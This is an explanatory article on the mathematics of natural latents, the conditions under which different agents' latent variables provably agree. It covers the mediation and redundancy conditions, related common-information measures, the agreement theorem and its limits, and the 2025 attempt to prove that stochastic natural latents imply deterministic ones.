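# Natural latents: when different agents' latent variables provably agree

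## The question and the two conditions

A latent variable, or latent, is a quantity that is not directly observed but that a model uses to explain observations. Temperature is a latent for the molecules of a gas, and a die's bias is a latent for a series of rolls. A natural latent is a latent that satisfies two conditions, mediation and redundancy, over two or more observed parts of the world. These conditions are relevant to whether two agents who predict the world equally well also use the same concepts to make their predictions.

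Suppose Alice and Bob each have a probabilistic model of the same environment, and both models assign the same probabilities to two observables, X1 and X2. *Why Care About Natural Latents?*, a May 2024 post, gives an example in which Alice treats a list of numbers as independent rolls of one biased die, while Bob predicts the same numbers with a large neural network. X1 is the first hundred numbers and X2 is the next hundred. Alice's model contains a variable for the die's bias, and Bob's contains many activations. The matching probabilities do not by themselves establish that anything in Bob's network corresponds to the bias.

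A model specifies a latent Λ by the probabilities P[Λ | X1, X2], which the agreed distribution P[X1, X2] does not constrain. Two agents can therefore have quite different latents and still make the same predictions about the observables.

John Wentworth and David Lorell, who work on AI alignment (the problem of making AI systems pursue what people intend), published the mathematics of natural latents in a forum post in December 2023. Their 2025 paper, *Natural Latents*, restated it for latents that each observable nearly determines. The accompanying post, also titled *Natural Latents*, describes the paper as an overhaul of an earlier version, in which latents could have randomness of their own. Wentworth and Lorell cite the philosopher W. V. O. Quine's *On empirically equivalent systems of the world* (1975) for the problem that different models can make the same testable predictions with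 very different internal structures. Quine also held that meaning and reference are indeterminate, a thesis covered in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation*. In practice, people do converge on concepts, and babies learn new words from a handful of examples. Wentworth and Lorell wanted conditions that guarantee such convergence.

### Measures of information

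Both conditions need a measure of how much one variable reveals about another. Information theory supplies it in bits, using logarithms to base 2.

The entropy of a variable, H(X) = −Σ P[x] log2 P[x], is the average uncertainty about its value. A fair coin has 1 bit of entropy, a choice among four equally likely values has 2, and a constant has none. Conditional entropy, H(Y | X), is the average uncertainty about Y that remains after seeing X. If X is a fair coin and Y is a noisy copy that differs from it one time in ten, someone who sees X still faces a 90/10 guess about Y, so H(Y | X) is 0.469 bits. Mutual information, I(X; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | X), is the reduction in uncertainty about Y from seeing X, which here is 1 − 0.469 = 0.531 bits.

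Two dependent variables can become independent given a third. Suppose you pick at random between a coin that lands heads 90% of the time and one that lands tails 90% of the time, then flip the chosen coin twice. The two flips, X1 and X2, agree 82% of the time and share 0.32 bits of information. But if you know which coin you picked, Λ, the first flip gives no further information about the second. The conditional mutual information I(X1; X2 | Λ), which is the information X1 and X2 still share given Λ, is therefore zero.

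The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, D(P‖Q) = Σ P[x] log2(P[x]/Q[x]), measures the error of using a distribution Q when P is the true one. Treating a 90/10 coin as fair gives an error of 0.531 bits. This equals the mutual information for the noisy copy because mutual information is itself a KL divergence, measuring the error of treating dependent variables as independent.

### Mediation and redundancy

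A latent satisfies mediation if the observables are independent given its value:

P[X1, X2 | Λ] = P[X1 | Λ] · P[X2 | Λ]

Such a latent is a mediator, meaning that it accounts for all the dependence between X1 and X2. The error in this condition is the KL divergence between the true joint distribution P[Λ, X1, X2] and the product P[Λ] P[X1 | Λ] P[X2 | Λ], which equals I(X1; X2 | Λ).

In Wentworth and Lorell's 2025 form, redundancy holds if each observable alone determines the latent's value, so that Λ = f1(X1) = f2(X2) for some functions f1 and f2. In the approximate version, H(Λ | X1) and H(Λ | X2) are both at most some small ε. They call a latent of this kind a redund. A looser form requires only that neither observable add information about the latent once the other is known, so that I(Λ; X2 | X1) and I(Λ; X1 | X2) are zero or small.

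Either condition is easy to satisfy alone. A copy of X1 is always a mediator, because once X1 is known, X2 can add nothing about it. A constant is always a redund, because it can be computed from any observable. Neither works as a shared concept, because the copy includes every private detail of X1 and the constant carries no information. According to *Stability of natural latents in information theoretic terms*, a mediator contains essentially all the information that the observables have in common, and a redund contains essentially no other information. A natural latent satisfies both conditions, exactly or to within a stated error.

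### An exact case and the existence rule

Let X1 and X2 each take a value from 1 to 4. A fair coin decides whether both fall in {1, 2} or both in {3, 4}. Within the chosen set, each variable takes either value with probability 1/2, independently of the other. Eight of the sixteen pairs are possible, and each has probability 1/8.

The block label is a natural latent with no error. Either observable alone reveals the block. Within a block, each of the four pairs has probability 1/4, which is 1/2 × 1/2, so the observables are independent given the label. The label carries 1 bit. X1 and X2 also share exactly 1 bit, because each has 2 bits of entropy and seeing one reduces the uncertainty about the other to 1 bit. Other latents over the same pair fail at least one of the two conditions.

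| Latent | Entropy (bits) | Mediation error | Redundancy error from X1 | Redundancy error from X2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A constant | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| The block label | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A copy of X1 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| X1 and X2 together | 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The example generalises, and Wentworth and Lorell conclude that an exact natural latent exists if and only if the observables are independent given the value of a deterministic constraint between them. If Λ is an exact natural latent, redundancy implies the deterministic constraint f1(X1) = f2(X2) with probability 1, and mediation implies that X1 and X2 are independent given the value of that constraint. Conversely, if two observables are independent given the value of such a constraint, that value satisfies both conditions and is a natural latent.

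This rule requires every pair of values with f1(x1) ≠ f2(x2) to have probability zero. If every pair has positive probability, the latent must be a constant, and a constant mediates between observables only if they are already independent. Interesting cases outside toy examples therefore nearly always satisfy the conditions only approximately.

### A gas and a die

Temperature is the standard physical example. In an ideal gas at equilibrium in a fixed container, X1 and X2 can be the detailed molecular states of two well-separated chunks, each containing a great many molecules. Either chunk gives a very precise estimate of the temperature, and the two estimates almost always agree closely, which is an approximate deterministic constraint on X1 and X2. Chaotic motion removes most other dependence between distant chunks, so their states are nearly independent given the temperature.

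Whether temperature mediates between chunks of gas depends on the set-up. Chunks that touch influence each other directly, which temperature does not account for. If the observer is also unsure how much gas the container holds, temperature alone no longer mediates, because one dense chunk makes other dense chunks more likely. Temperature and pressure together then take its place. Wentworth and Lorell use the gas as an intuitive example and do not calculate an error for it.

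Redundancy is strong if any one observable suffices to determine the latent, and weak if all the observables but one suffice, whichever one is left out. The two are the same when there are only two observables, but they can differ when there are more. Suppose a die of unknown bias is rolled 1000 times and each roll is an observable. The rolls are independent given the bias, so mediation holds exactly. No single roll comes close to determining the bias, but any 999 rolls give almost the same estimate as all 1000, so the bias satisfies at best weak redundancy over single rolls.

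Weak redundancy becomes strong redundancy if the rolls are grouped into two observables, with X1 as the first 500 rolls and X2 as the last 500. With only two observables, "all but one" and "any one" mean the same thing. The proven error bound for many observables grows with their number, so two large observables usually give a much better bound than a thousand small ones. But the die's bias must then be estimated from 500 rolls instead of 999. For a face with a probability near 1/6, 500 rolls give a standard error of about 1.7 percentage points, against 1.2 for the full thousand. Grouping would not be useful with only three rolls.

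The bias fits the redundancy condition less well than this suggests. It is a real number, and no finite run determines all its digits, so H(Λ | X1) is infinite unless one rounds the bias first. *Approximate natural latents have exact prices* uses the looser measure I(Λ; X2 | X1), which is the information the second run adds about the bias once the first is known. For a die with two outcomes, this is about half a bit, however long the runs are. A second run of equal length doubles the data and so halves the variance of the estimate, which adds ½ log2 2 bits. A six-sided die has five free probabilities, so by the same reasoning either half alone lacks about 2.5 bits that the other would add.

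Coarse rounding makes the bias easier to recover from one half, but the two halves still share information about where the bias lies between the rounded values. For observables with a joint Gaussian distribution, *Two classical answers to what do two variables share* puts the best balance between the two errors at about a fifth of a bit. Long runs of rolls behave much like Gaussian variables, so more data probably will not drive both errors to zero. But the information the runs share grows with their length, so the errors become small relative to it.

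The observed frequencies fail both conditions, even though, unlike the bias, they can be computed from the rolls without any uncertainty. Given the frequencies over all 1000 rolls, any 999 of the rolls reveal the last one exactly, because counting the faces shows which is missing. The two halves of the rolls are also strongly dependent given the frequencies. If there were 170 sixes in all and 82 in the first half, the second half must contain 88. Weak redundancy fails as well, because 999 rolls leave the final counts exactly as uncertain as the missing roll, about 2.6 bits for a nearly fair die. Both conditions fail because the last digits of the frequencies contain information about the particular rolls. A bias known only to within a percentage point or two does not include those digits.

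### Common information before natural latents

Information theorists studied both conditions in the 1970s, when they tried to define what two variables have in common. In 1973, Péter Gács and János Körner proposed counting only the information that can be computed from either variable alone. In the notation of Yu and Tan's *Common Information, Noise Stability, and Their Extensions* (2022), their common information is the largest entropy H(f(X1)) over pairs of functions f and g with f(X1) = g(X2) with probability 1, which is the entropy of the largest exact redund.

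*On Common Information and Related Characteristics of Correlated Information Sources* (Ahlswede and Körner, 1974 manuscript, published 2006) identifies this redund as a block label. A value of X1 and a value of X2 are linked if the pair has positive probability, and each connected group of values is a block. A function that can be computed from X1 alone and also from X2 alone must be constant within each block. If there is only one block, the common information is zero, however strong the correlation. *Chain Independence and Common Information* (Makarychev and Makarychev, 2012) gives a new proof that even long sequences of independent pairs yield nothing in common unless the table of joint probabilities has this block form.

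Wyner (1975), in *The common information of two dependent random variables*, started from mediation instead. He defined common information as the minimum of I(X1, X2; W) over all variables W given which X1 and X2 are independent. This is the least information an exact mediator can carry about the observables. Wyner thought the Gács–Körner definition was wrong because it depends only on which pairs have probability zero. Ahlswede and Körner thought "common information" was a misleading name for Wyner's quantity, because it can exceed the mutual information, and they thought a measure of what two variables have in common should not. They also thought it was meaningless to search for the single right notion, because each definition depends on how encoders and decoders are connected.

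The three quantities always stand in the same order:

Gács–Körner ≤ mutual information ≤ Wyner

Ahlswede and Körner proved that Wyner's quantity equals the mutual information exactly when the Gács–Körner quantity does, which happens when all the correlation is "of deterministic character". This is an older statement of the rule for when exact natural latents exist. An exact natural latent is a redund, so its entropy is at most the Gács–Körner quantity, and a mediator, so its entropy is at least Wyner's. The Gács–Körner quantity, the mutual information and Wyner's quantity must therefore be equal, and in the block example they are all 1 bit. Conversely, if the block label carries all the mutual information, no dependence remains within the blocks, so the label is a mediator.

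A little noise makes the three quantities unequal. Let X2 be a copy of a fair bit X1, except that 1% of the time an independent fair bit replaces it. *Two classical answers to what do two variables share* shows that the mutual information then drops only from 1 bit to 0.955, but the Gács–Körner quantity drops from 1 to 0, because every pair of values is now possible. If the copy instead differs from X1 10% of the time, the three quantities are 0, 0.531 and 0.873 bits. Yu and Tan note that the Gács–Körner quantity is zero for most sources that are not pathological.

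The gap sets a minimum on the errors of an approximate natural latent. *Approximate natural latents have exact prices* derives an identity from the chain rule for mutual information that holds for any latent and any distribution of the observables:

I(Λ; X2 | X1) + I(Λ; X1 | X2) = I(Λ; X1, X2) − I(X1; X2) + I(X1; X2 | Λ)

The left side is the total redundancy error in the looser form, and the last term is the mediation error. For an exact mediator, the last term is zero and I(Λ; X1, X2) is at least Wyner's quantity. For the 10% noisy copy, the redundancy errors of any exact mediator therefore total at least 0.873 − 0.531 = 0.342 bits.

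## The agreement theorem and what it assumes

Natural latents are usually only approximate, so a useful agreement theorem has to allow for errors. Wentworth and Lorell call theirs "Mediator Determines Redund". If Λ mediates between X1 and X2, and Λ′ is a redund over the same two observables, then Λ determines Λ′. In the approximate version, the errors limit how uncertain someone who knows Λ can still be about Λ′:

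H(Λ′ | Λ) ≤ I(X1; X2 | Λ) + H(Λ′ | X1) + H(Λ′ | X2)

The first term on the right is the mediation error of Λ, and the other two are the redundancy errors of Λ′. If all three are zero, Λ′ is a function of Λ. Intuitively, a redund contains only what X1 and X2 have in common, and a mediator contains all of it.

### The proof

Wentworth and Lorell prove the theorem with Bayesian network diagrams, which show how a joint distribution factors into simpler ones. The same bound follows in three steps from standard facts about entropy.

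1. Split the uncertainty about Λ′ given Λ into the part that X1 would remove and the part that would remain: H(Λ′ | Λ) = I(Λ′; X1 | Λ) + H(Λ′ | Λ, X1). Extra knowledge never raises entropy on average, so the last term is at most H(Λ′ | X1).
2. Adding X2 to one side of a mutual information cannot lower it, so I(Λ′; X1 | Λ) ≤ I(Λ′, X2; X1 | Λ). By the chain rule, the right side equals I(X1; X2 | Λ) + I(Λ′; X1 | Λ, X2).
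3. X1 cannot remove more uncertainty about Λ′ than there is, so I(Λ′; X1 | Λ, X2) is at most H(Λ′ | Λ, X2), which is at most H(Λ′ | X2).

Adding the three bounds gives the theorem. The argument uses only two observables. If there are more, it works for any two that each reveal Λ′.

### The smallest mediator and the largest redund

A natural latent is a redund, so by the theorem it is a function of every mediator. It is also a mediator, so it determines every redund. It is therefore the smallest mediator and the largest redund. In the earlier block example, the block label, a copy of X1 and the pair (X1, X2) are all mediators, and each determines the label. The label determines the only other redund in the table, the constant.

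Two natural latents over the same observables therefore determine each other. If they are exact, they differ only in the labels of their values. If every error is at most ε, each latent has at most 3ε bits of entropy given the other.

Wentworth and Lorell also suggest, without proof, that these properties make natural latents likely to appear in many kinds of optimised system. A system that predicts some observables from others through a narrow channel benefits from sending the smallest mediator, and one that must keep working after losing any one input benefits from tracking the largest redund.

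### When Alice can guarantee a translation

Suppose Alice and Bob agree on P[X1, X2] and each uses a latent that mediates between X1 and X2, but Alice does not know which mediator Bob uses. Wentworth and Lorell's translatability theorem states that she can guarantee that her latent ΛA is a function of his latent ΛB if and only if ΛA is natural.

The "if" part is the smallest-mediator result. For the "only if" part, Bob's latent could be a copy of X1, which is always a mediator, so Alice's guarantee requires ΛA to be a function of X1. Bob could also use a copy of X2, so ΛA must be a function of X2 too. ΛA is therefore a redund, and it is a mediator by assumption. Without that assumption, ΛA could be a constant, which is a function of anything Bob might use. The argument also works with errors. If Alice wants at most ε bits of uncertainty about ΛA given any mediator Bob might use, both of her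 redundancy errors must be at most ε.

*Maximum redund=Maximal redund, Minimum mediator=Minimal mediator, & Naturality=Shrinking regimes of tradeoffs* defines a minimal mediator as one that every other mediator approximately determines. By the same argument about copies, any minimal mediator is an approximate natural latent. The corresponding statement for redunds is false, because for the 10% noisy copy the largest exact redund is a constant, which explains none of the dependence.

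The "only if" part assumes that Bob may use any mediator as his latent, including a copy of X1. An agent with that latent has memorised half of the data, and few real agents would model the world that way. If Alice knows something about Bob's model, she may need less than a natural latent. Suppose Bob always keeps a full record of X1 in the block example, whatever else he tracks. Alice can then use a copy of X1 as her own latent, which is a mediator and a function of Bob's latent, but not a redund. The theorem therefore gives the requirement for a guarantee that covers every mediator Bob might use. It does not show that two agents who share a concept must share a natural latent.

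Wentworth and Lorell also apply the result to scientific theories. Suppose an old theory correctly predicts two parts of the world, and a new theory introduces latents that explain all the interaction between those parts. Any natural latent of the old theory over the two parts is then a function of the new theory's latents, so the old concept carries over to the new theory.

### A worked example with coins

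Wentworth and Lorell calculate the bound for a case in which Carol flips a coin of unknown bias in two batches of 1,000 flips, X1 and X2. Her prior for the bias, Λ, is uniform between 0 and 1. Λ′ is the median of the first batch, which shows whether heads or tails came up more often.

The flips are independent given the bias, so the mediation error is zero. The first batch determines its own median, so H(Λ′ | X1) is also zero. The second batch nearly always has the same median unless the bias is close to one half. Summing over all possible pairs of head counts gives H(Λ′ | X2) ≈ 0.058 bits. A rough check gives a similar figure. A thousand flips locate the bias to within about 0.03, so the median is in real doubt only if the bias lies in an interval of width 0.06 around one half, where the uncertainty is about 1 bit.

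The paper's bound uses the larger redundancy error twice, which gives 0 + 2 × 0.058 ≈ 0.12 bits. Keeping the two errors separate, which Wentworth and Lorell leave as an exercise, gives 0 + 0 + 0.058 = 0.058 bits.

The true value of H(Λ′ | Λ) is lower still, about 0.041 bits by a normal approximation. Someone who sees only the second batch is unsure about both the bias and the random variation in the first batch, and these two sources of error have about equal variance. Knowing the bias removes one of them, which shrinks the doubtful interval by a factor of √2. The median has 1 bit of entropy, and knowing the bias removes about 96% of it. The median, however, gives little information about the exact bias.

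### Shared observables and complete explanations

The theorem requires Alice and Bob to divide the world into the same observables, X1 and X2. They may disagree about everything outside these observables, but a different division can give a different natural latent. For example, the world might consist of two independent fair bits, a and b, and their copies, c = a and d = b. If X1 is (a, b) and X2 is (c, d), the natural latent is the pair (a, b), which carries 2 bits. If X1 is (a, c) and X2 is (b, d), the observables are independent and the natural latent is a constant. Two agents could therefore agree on the probability of every outcome and still find different natural latents if they grouped the bits differently.

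Bob's latent must also explain all the dependence between the observables, at least within his own model. Any dependence it leaves unexplained adds directly to the bound. If it leaves half a bit unexplained, Alice's latent may have half a bit of entropy given his, even if hers is perfect. This condition is easier to meet if ΛB includes all of Bob's internal variables, but the conclusion is then weaker, because Alice's latent is a function of the whole collection and need not correspond to any single variable in it.

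The theorem also does not limit how hard that function is to compute. Bob could store X1 in an encrypted form that has only one possible decryption. His latent would then determine X1, and therefore Alice's latent, but computing either without the key might be infeasible in practice. Entropy measures whether the information is present, regardless of how much computation it takes to extract.

### A joint distribution over both latents

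The proof treats Λ and Λ′ as variables in one joint distribution, but neither agent's model contains the other's latent.

For deterministic natural latents, this is a minor problem. If ΛA is exactly a function of X1, Bob's model already determines how ΛA relates to ΛB. If ΛA is only approximately a function of X1, many joint distributions may fit both models, but the bound holds in all of them because its mediation term depends only on Bob's model and its redundancy terms depend only on Alice's. Latents with their own randomness need a further assumption about how the two agents' randomness is related, and they support only a weaker guarantee.

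### Equal predictions and tiny mixtures

The remaining premise is that Alice and Bob assign the same probabilities to the observables. Real agents would at best agree approximately, and a small difference in predictions does not guarantee a small difference in natural latents. *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures*, which Wentworth published in June 2024, gives a counterexample.

X1 and X2 are strings of a million bits each, the input and output of a communication channel. Under a distribution P0, the channel works perfectly, so X1 is uniformly random and X2 = X1. Under Q0, the channel is broken, so X1 and X2 are independent and uniformly random. Alice and Bob each favour one of these distributions but give the other a tiny weight:

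P = (1 − 2^−50) P0 + 2^−50 Q0 (Alice)

Q = 2^−50 P0 + (1 − 2^−50) Q0 (Bob)

The KL divergence between P and Q is about 50 bits in either direction. The strings almost always match under P and almost never match under Q. Q gives each matching pair about 2^−50 times the probability that P does, and the same ratio holds for non-matching pairs with P and Q swapped.

For Alice, a copy of X1, which carries a million bits, is an approximate natural latent. It mediates exactly, and X1 reveals it exactly. X2 fails to reveal it only if the channel is broken, which gives an error of about 1,000,000 × 2^−50, or 2^−30 bits (about a billionth of a bit). For Bob, a constant, which carries no information, is an approximate natural latent. It is exactly redundant, and the dependence it leaves unexplained is also about 2^−30 bits.

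The same construction works for a channel of N bits and a weight of 2^−n. The errors are about N × 2^−n, the KL divergence is about n bits, and the latents differ by N bits. If N = 2^(n/2), the errors shrink towards zero as n grows, while the difference between the latents grows exponentially in the divergence. So no bound proportional to the KL divergence can hold.

The post accepts that P and Q are intuitively very different, since Alice expects a working channel and Bob a broken one, and it considers other measures of distance. But the problem also arises for predictions that are close in an ordinary sense. Suppose that 999 times in 1,000 both ends of the channel show that no message was sent, and that Alice and Bob disagree only about the remaining cases. The KL divergence falls to 0.05 bits, and the two agents' probabilities for any event differ by at most 0.001. Their natural latents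 still differ by 1,000 bits on average.

If the channel stays in one state, a single message and its output are enough to convince both agents which state it is in, which removes their disagreement. A commenter on the post doubted that the sensitivity is a defect, because a short paper about one decisive experiment can rightly change how researchers divide up a system. Another suggestion in the discussion was that realistic agents would keep a separate latent for each hypothesis instead of finding one for the mixture, as people do when they have two incompatible theories.

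The post gives a partial fix based on resampling, in which each agent's latent consists of a fresh draw of X1 given X2 and a fresh draw of X2 given X1. Alice's draws nearly always reproduce the shared string, while Bob's are nearly always noise. The two latents still differ by about a million bits in how much information they carry about the observables. But Alice and Bob agree, to within about 100 bits on average, on what a given value of the latent implies about the observables. Wentworth added a general bound of this kind in July 2024. It grows with the number of observables, and he called it mediocre.

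### Latents that stay natural as the weights change

Another approach requires latents to remain natural when the weights of a mixture change. *A Robust Natural Latent Over A Mixed Distribution Is Natural*, Wentworth's August 2024 post, starts from the question of what makes the redness of a marker and the redness of a car the same property. It considers a mixture of distributions P1, …, Pk with weights α1, …, αk, and a latent with fixed probabilities given the observables.

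In the simplest version of the theorem, the latent has errors of at most ε for every choice of weights. The permitted choices include putting all the weight on any one component, so the errors are also at most ε under each component.

The post also states a version that assumes less. The errors need only be at most ε at one choice of weights, with a slope of zero as the weights change. The post concludes that the errors under component j are at most ε/αj. This is correct for redundancy, because the mixture's redundancy error is at least the weighted average of the components' errors, but it can fail for mediation. For example, two fair bits might always match under one component and always differ under the other. In an equal mixture they are independent, so a constant has no mediation error, and the slope is zero because the error is at its minimum. Yet the constant has a mediation error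 of 1 bit under each component. The post's proof mistakenly treats an average under one component as an average under all of them. If the slope is zero over a range of weights, the conclusion does hold for observables with finitely many values, because the error is then the same at all weights.

Neither latent in the channel example passes the simple version of the test. The constant leaves a million bits unexplained when all the weight is on P0, and X2 gives no information about a copy of X1 when all the weight is on Q0. But a latent that equals X1 if the strings match and is blank otherwise has practically zero mediation error at any weights. Someone who sees just one string is unsure only whether the other matches, so the redundancy errors never exceed 1 bit. Under P and Q themselves, all its errors are far below a billionth of a bit.

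Alice and Bob could therefore both use this latent. They would disagree only about how much information to expect from it, since Alice would expect a million bits and Bob about a billionth of a bit. The counterexample rules out the claim that any two natural latents must agree when predictions are close. It leaves open whether agents with close predictions can always find a natural latent they can both use.

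### Programs instead of probabilities

*A Solomonoff Inductor Walks Into a Bar* works with the lengths of computer programs instead of comparing probability distributions. A Solomonoff inductor is an idealised predictor that considers every program that could have produced its data and gives shorter programs more weight. The Kolmogorov complexity K(x) is the length of the shortest program that outputs the string x, and K(y | x) is the length of the shortest program that outputs y when given x.

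The observables are now particular strings x1, …, xn, and a latent is also a string. Λ satisfies mediation if Λ plus a separate string of leftover detail for each xi describes all the data using at most ε bits more than the shortest description. Λ′ satisfies redundancy if, for each xi, Λ′ plus some leftover detail describes that xi using at most ε′ bits more than its shortest description. The post proves that K(Λ′ | Λ) is then at most of the order of ε + ε′ + log K(x), where x is the whole data set. A short program can therefore compute the redund from the mediator, and the results about the smallest mediator, the largest redund and the agreement of two natural latents carry over.

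In the story behind the post's title, a customer in a foreign bar points at an unfamiliar drink and asks for "one of those", and the bartender serves what the customer expected. The post explains this by supposing that both sort the drinks into groups, with a natural latent within each group and no shared information between groups. If such a grouping exists, it is unique, because any two drinks that share information must be in the same group. The customer and the bartender therefore use the same groups, and their latents for each group are nearly equivalent.

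This version needs no joint distribution over the two latents and is much less sensitive to small differences in the agents' expectations. If the channel's two strings match, the shared string is a natural latent for both agents, whatever they expected beforehand. Agents that use different programming languages can add the length of a translator between the languages to the errors.

But this version assumes equal data instead of equal predictions. Both agents must observe the same strings, already divided into the same pieces, which the post calls its "most egregious simplification". Kolmogorov complexity is also uncomputable, and the logarithmic terms make the result informative only for long strings. A reviewer notes below the post that it contains no rigorous example of such a latent, and suggests that one could probably make one by running a complex program on long random inputs, so that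 the outputs share the program.

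## Does a stochastic natural latent imply a deterministic one?

The agreement theorem applies to latents that each observable nearly determines. Many useful latents, such as a coin's exact bias, don't meet this requirement. Wentworth and Lorell therefore use two definitions of a natural latent, and they spent much of 2025 trying to prove that whenever a latent satisfies the looser definition, some latent approximately satisfies the stricter one.

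### The two definitions

A stochastic natural latent with error ε satisfies:

I(X1; X2 | Λ) ≤ ε,  I(Λ; X2 | X1) ≤ ε,  I(Λ; X1 | X2) ≤ ε

A deterministic natural latent with error ε satisfies:

I(X1; X2 | Λ) ≤ ε,  H(Λ | X1) ≤ ε,  H(Λ | X2) ≤ ε

Both definitions have the same mediation condition. Their redundancy errors differ by H(Λ | X1, X2), the randomness left in the latent once both observables are known, because H(Λ | X1) = I(Λ; X2 | X1) + H(Λ | X1, X2). Every deterministic natural latent is therefore also a stochastic one. The converse is false, because appending ten independent coin flips to an exact deterministic natural latent leaves the stochastic error at zero but raises the deterministic error to 10 bits.

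Carol's coin shows the difference in a less artificial case. The stochastic errors of the exact bias total about 1 bit, while its deterministic errors are infinite. The first binary digit of the bias shows only whether the bias is above one half. By a normal approximation, someone who sees either batch has 0.04 bits of uncertainty about this digit. But the digit leaves unexplained about 2.9 of the roughly 3.9 bits of information that the two batches share.

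Wentworth and Lorell introduced the stricter definition in a 2024 post, *(Approximately) Deterministic Natural Latents*, because it gives shorter proofs and better bounds. It also makes the latent unique up to a relabelling of its values. Suppose Alice and Bob each use an exact block label with private coin flips appended. Both latents are stochastic natural latents, but neither determines the other. Alice can guarantee only that her latent is a random function of Bob's. Even that requires assuming that the two latents are independent given the observables, as Wentworth and Lorell explain in the discussion of a May 2025 post, *$500 + $500 Bounty Problem*.

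### The exact case and the conjecture

If a stochastic natural latent has no error, a deterministic one exists too. Exact redundancy means that P[Λ | X1] = P[Λ | X2] for every pair of values with positive probability. All the values in a connected block therefore give the same distribution over Λ, so Λ depends on the observables only through the block label, and the rest of Λ is noise. The label is a redund, so by the agreement theorem Λ determines it. Removing the noise from Λ does not change the dependence between X1 and X2, so the label, like Λ, mediates perfectly.

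This argument fails when every pair of values has positive probability, because there is then only one block. In April 2025 Wentworth and Lorell offered $500 for a proof of an approximate version of the result, in which the existence of a stochastic natural latent with error ε implies the existence of a deterministic one with error of roughly ε. They would accept 2ε or 3ε, and the bound had to hold for large errors as well as small ones.

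### The proof of August 2025

Wentworth and Lorell announced a proof in August 2025, in *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)*, and closed the bounty. They claimed a factor of 9. The proof had three steps:

1. Resample the latent by replacing it with a fresh draw from its distribution given just one of the observables. The other observable then adds nothing about the new latent, so one redundancy error is zero. The remaining errors should grow only by a constant factor.
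2. Improve the new latent until it is Pareto-optimal, meaning that no change can lower one of its errors without raising another.
3. Merge values of the latent. Calculus shows that if two values can both occur with the same observations, they must imply the same distribution over one of the observables. Merging them therefore makes no error worse, and after all such mergers the latent is an exact function of one observable.

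The third step depends on the first, because Pareto-optimal latents do not generally have this property unless one redundancy error is zero.

Wentworth and Lorell had argued for the resampling step in a separate post, *Resampling Conserves Redundancy (Approximately)*. They first considered a latent that reveals its value with a small probability z and is otherwise blank. This multiplies every error by z, so a bound proved for tiny errors would hold for errors of any size. They then replaced the KL divergence by an approximation for tiny errors, using natural logarithms:

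D(P‖Q) ≈ 2 Σ (√P − √Q)²

The right side is twice a squared Euclidean distance, so the rest of the proof could use ordinary geometry.

In October 2025, Jeremy Gillen and Alfred Harwood were working through the proof, hoping to improve the bound, when they found that this approximation is invalid. It comes from a Taylor series whose third-order term contains the factor ((√Q − √P)/√P)³. Making z smaller shrinks P and Q by the same proportion for every value the latent can reveal, so this factor stays the same. The third-order term does go to zero, because P multiplies the factor, but the second-order term goes to zero at the same rate, so the third-order term never becomes negligible relative to it.

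Suppose the latent has only one value to reveal, and P gives that value four times the probability that Q does. The KL divergence then stays about 27% above the approximation, however small z becomes. If the ratio is a million instead of four, the divergence is more than six times the approximation.

Gillen and Harwood also had a counterexample in which resampling increased the redundancy error more than tenfold. They first suspected a numerical error, as Wentworth and Lorell had when they saw similar cases. Further work produced a family of distributions for which the ratio of errors grows without limit, so the step fails for any constant factor.

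KL divergence allows this because it averages over the first of the two distributions. An outcome can be very rare under the original distribution, and so contribute little to the original error, but be much more common after resampling. Wentworth and Lorell proved a related result that keeps the original distribution as the reference, but it was not enough to repair the proof. Under that result, if one redraws the latent from X1 and then makes it depend only on X2, the divergence of the final distribution from the original is at most the sum of the two original redundancy errors.

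The agreement and translatability theorems do not depend on the failed proof, because Wentworth and Lorell state and prove them directly for deterministic latents. But Wentworth and Lorell had used the proof to argue that working only with deterministic latents lost no generality. They withdrew that claim in an update to the post that accompanies the paper.

### A repair with a different measure of error

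Lorell repaired the resampling step at the end of October 2025 by using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares each distribution with their average, M = (P + Q)/2:

JS(P, Q) = ½ D(P‖M) + ½ D(Q‖M)

The square root of this quantity satisfies the triangle inequality, which the original geometric argument needed and KL divergence violates. Let ε1 and ε2 be the redundancy errors from X1 and X2, and εm the mediation error, all measured this way. After resampling from X1, the redundancy error from X1 is zero, the redundancy error from X2 is at most (2√ε1 + √ε2)², and the mediation error is at most (2√ε1 + √εm)². Both bounds are at most 5(ε1 + ε2 + εm).

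This result covers only the first step of the August proof. The Jensen–Shannon divergence also never exceeds 1 bit, so it distinguishes poorly between a latent that leaves ten bits of dependence unexplained and one that leaves a million. Lorell was unsure whether the rest of the theory should adopt it.

### Evidence that the conjecture was true

The conjecture could still be true even though the resampling step failed, because a good deterministic latent might exist that resampling does not lead to. Gillen and Harwood (2026), in *Small Steps Towards Proving Stochastic → Deterministic Natural Latent*, looked for cases where the best deterministic latent is much worse than the best stochastic one.

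They began with simple latents that are available for any distribution. A constant has a total error of I(X1; X2), a copy of X1 has H(X1 | X2), and a copy of X2 has H(X2 | X1). The best deterministic latent therefore has a total error of at most the smallest of these three.

Two fair bits that differ with probability 0.1 show how a stochastic latent can do better. In Gillen and Harwood's numerical solutions for cases like this, the best latent is a noisy version of the shared bit. When X1 and X2 agree, it matches them about 95.5% of the time, and when they differ, it is a fair coin flip. The errors in bits, using the stochastic definition for the noisy bit and the deterministic definition for the others, are:

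| Latent | Mediation error | Redundancy error from X1 | Redundancy error from X2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A constant | 0.53 | 0 | 0 | 0.53 |
| A copy of X1 | 0 | 0 | 0.47 | 0.47 |
| The noisy shared bit | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.27 |

The best deterministic total in the table is about 1.75 times the stochastic one. The worst ratio Gillen and Harwood found was about 1.82, for fair bits that differ with probability 0.11, where a constant and a copy are equally bad. When each observable could take three values, the worst ratios were around 1.79. But their optimiser often got stuck at poor solutions, and this problem quickly got worse as the number of values increased.

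They hoped to turn this pattern into a proof by showing that every stochastic latent's error is at least some fixed fraction of the smallest of I(X1; X2), H(X1 | X2) and H(X2 | X1). A comment on their post gives a counterexample. Let X1 and X2 each be a string of 2k random bits, with the first k bits identical and the rest independent. All three quantities are k bits, but the shared half is a natural latent with no error. The example is consistent with the conjecture because the shared half is deterministic, but it shows that a proof must consider deterministic latents other than constants and full copies.

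Gillen and Harwood also tried treating a stochastic latent as a random mixture of deterministic ones. The convexity of KL divergence then gives an upper bound on the stochastic redundancy error, but the proof needs a lower bound.

### The machine-checked proof

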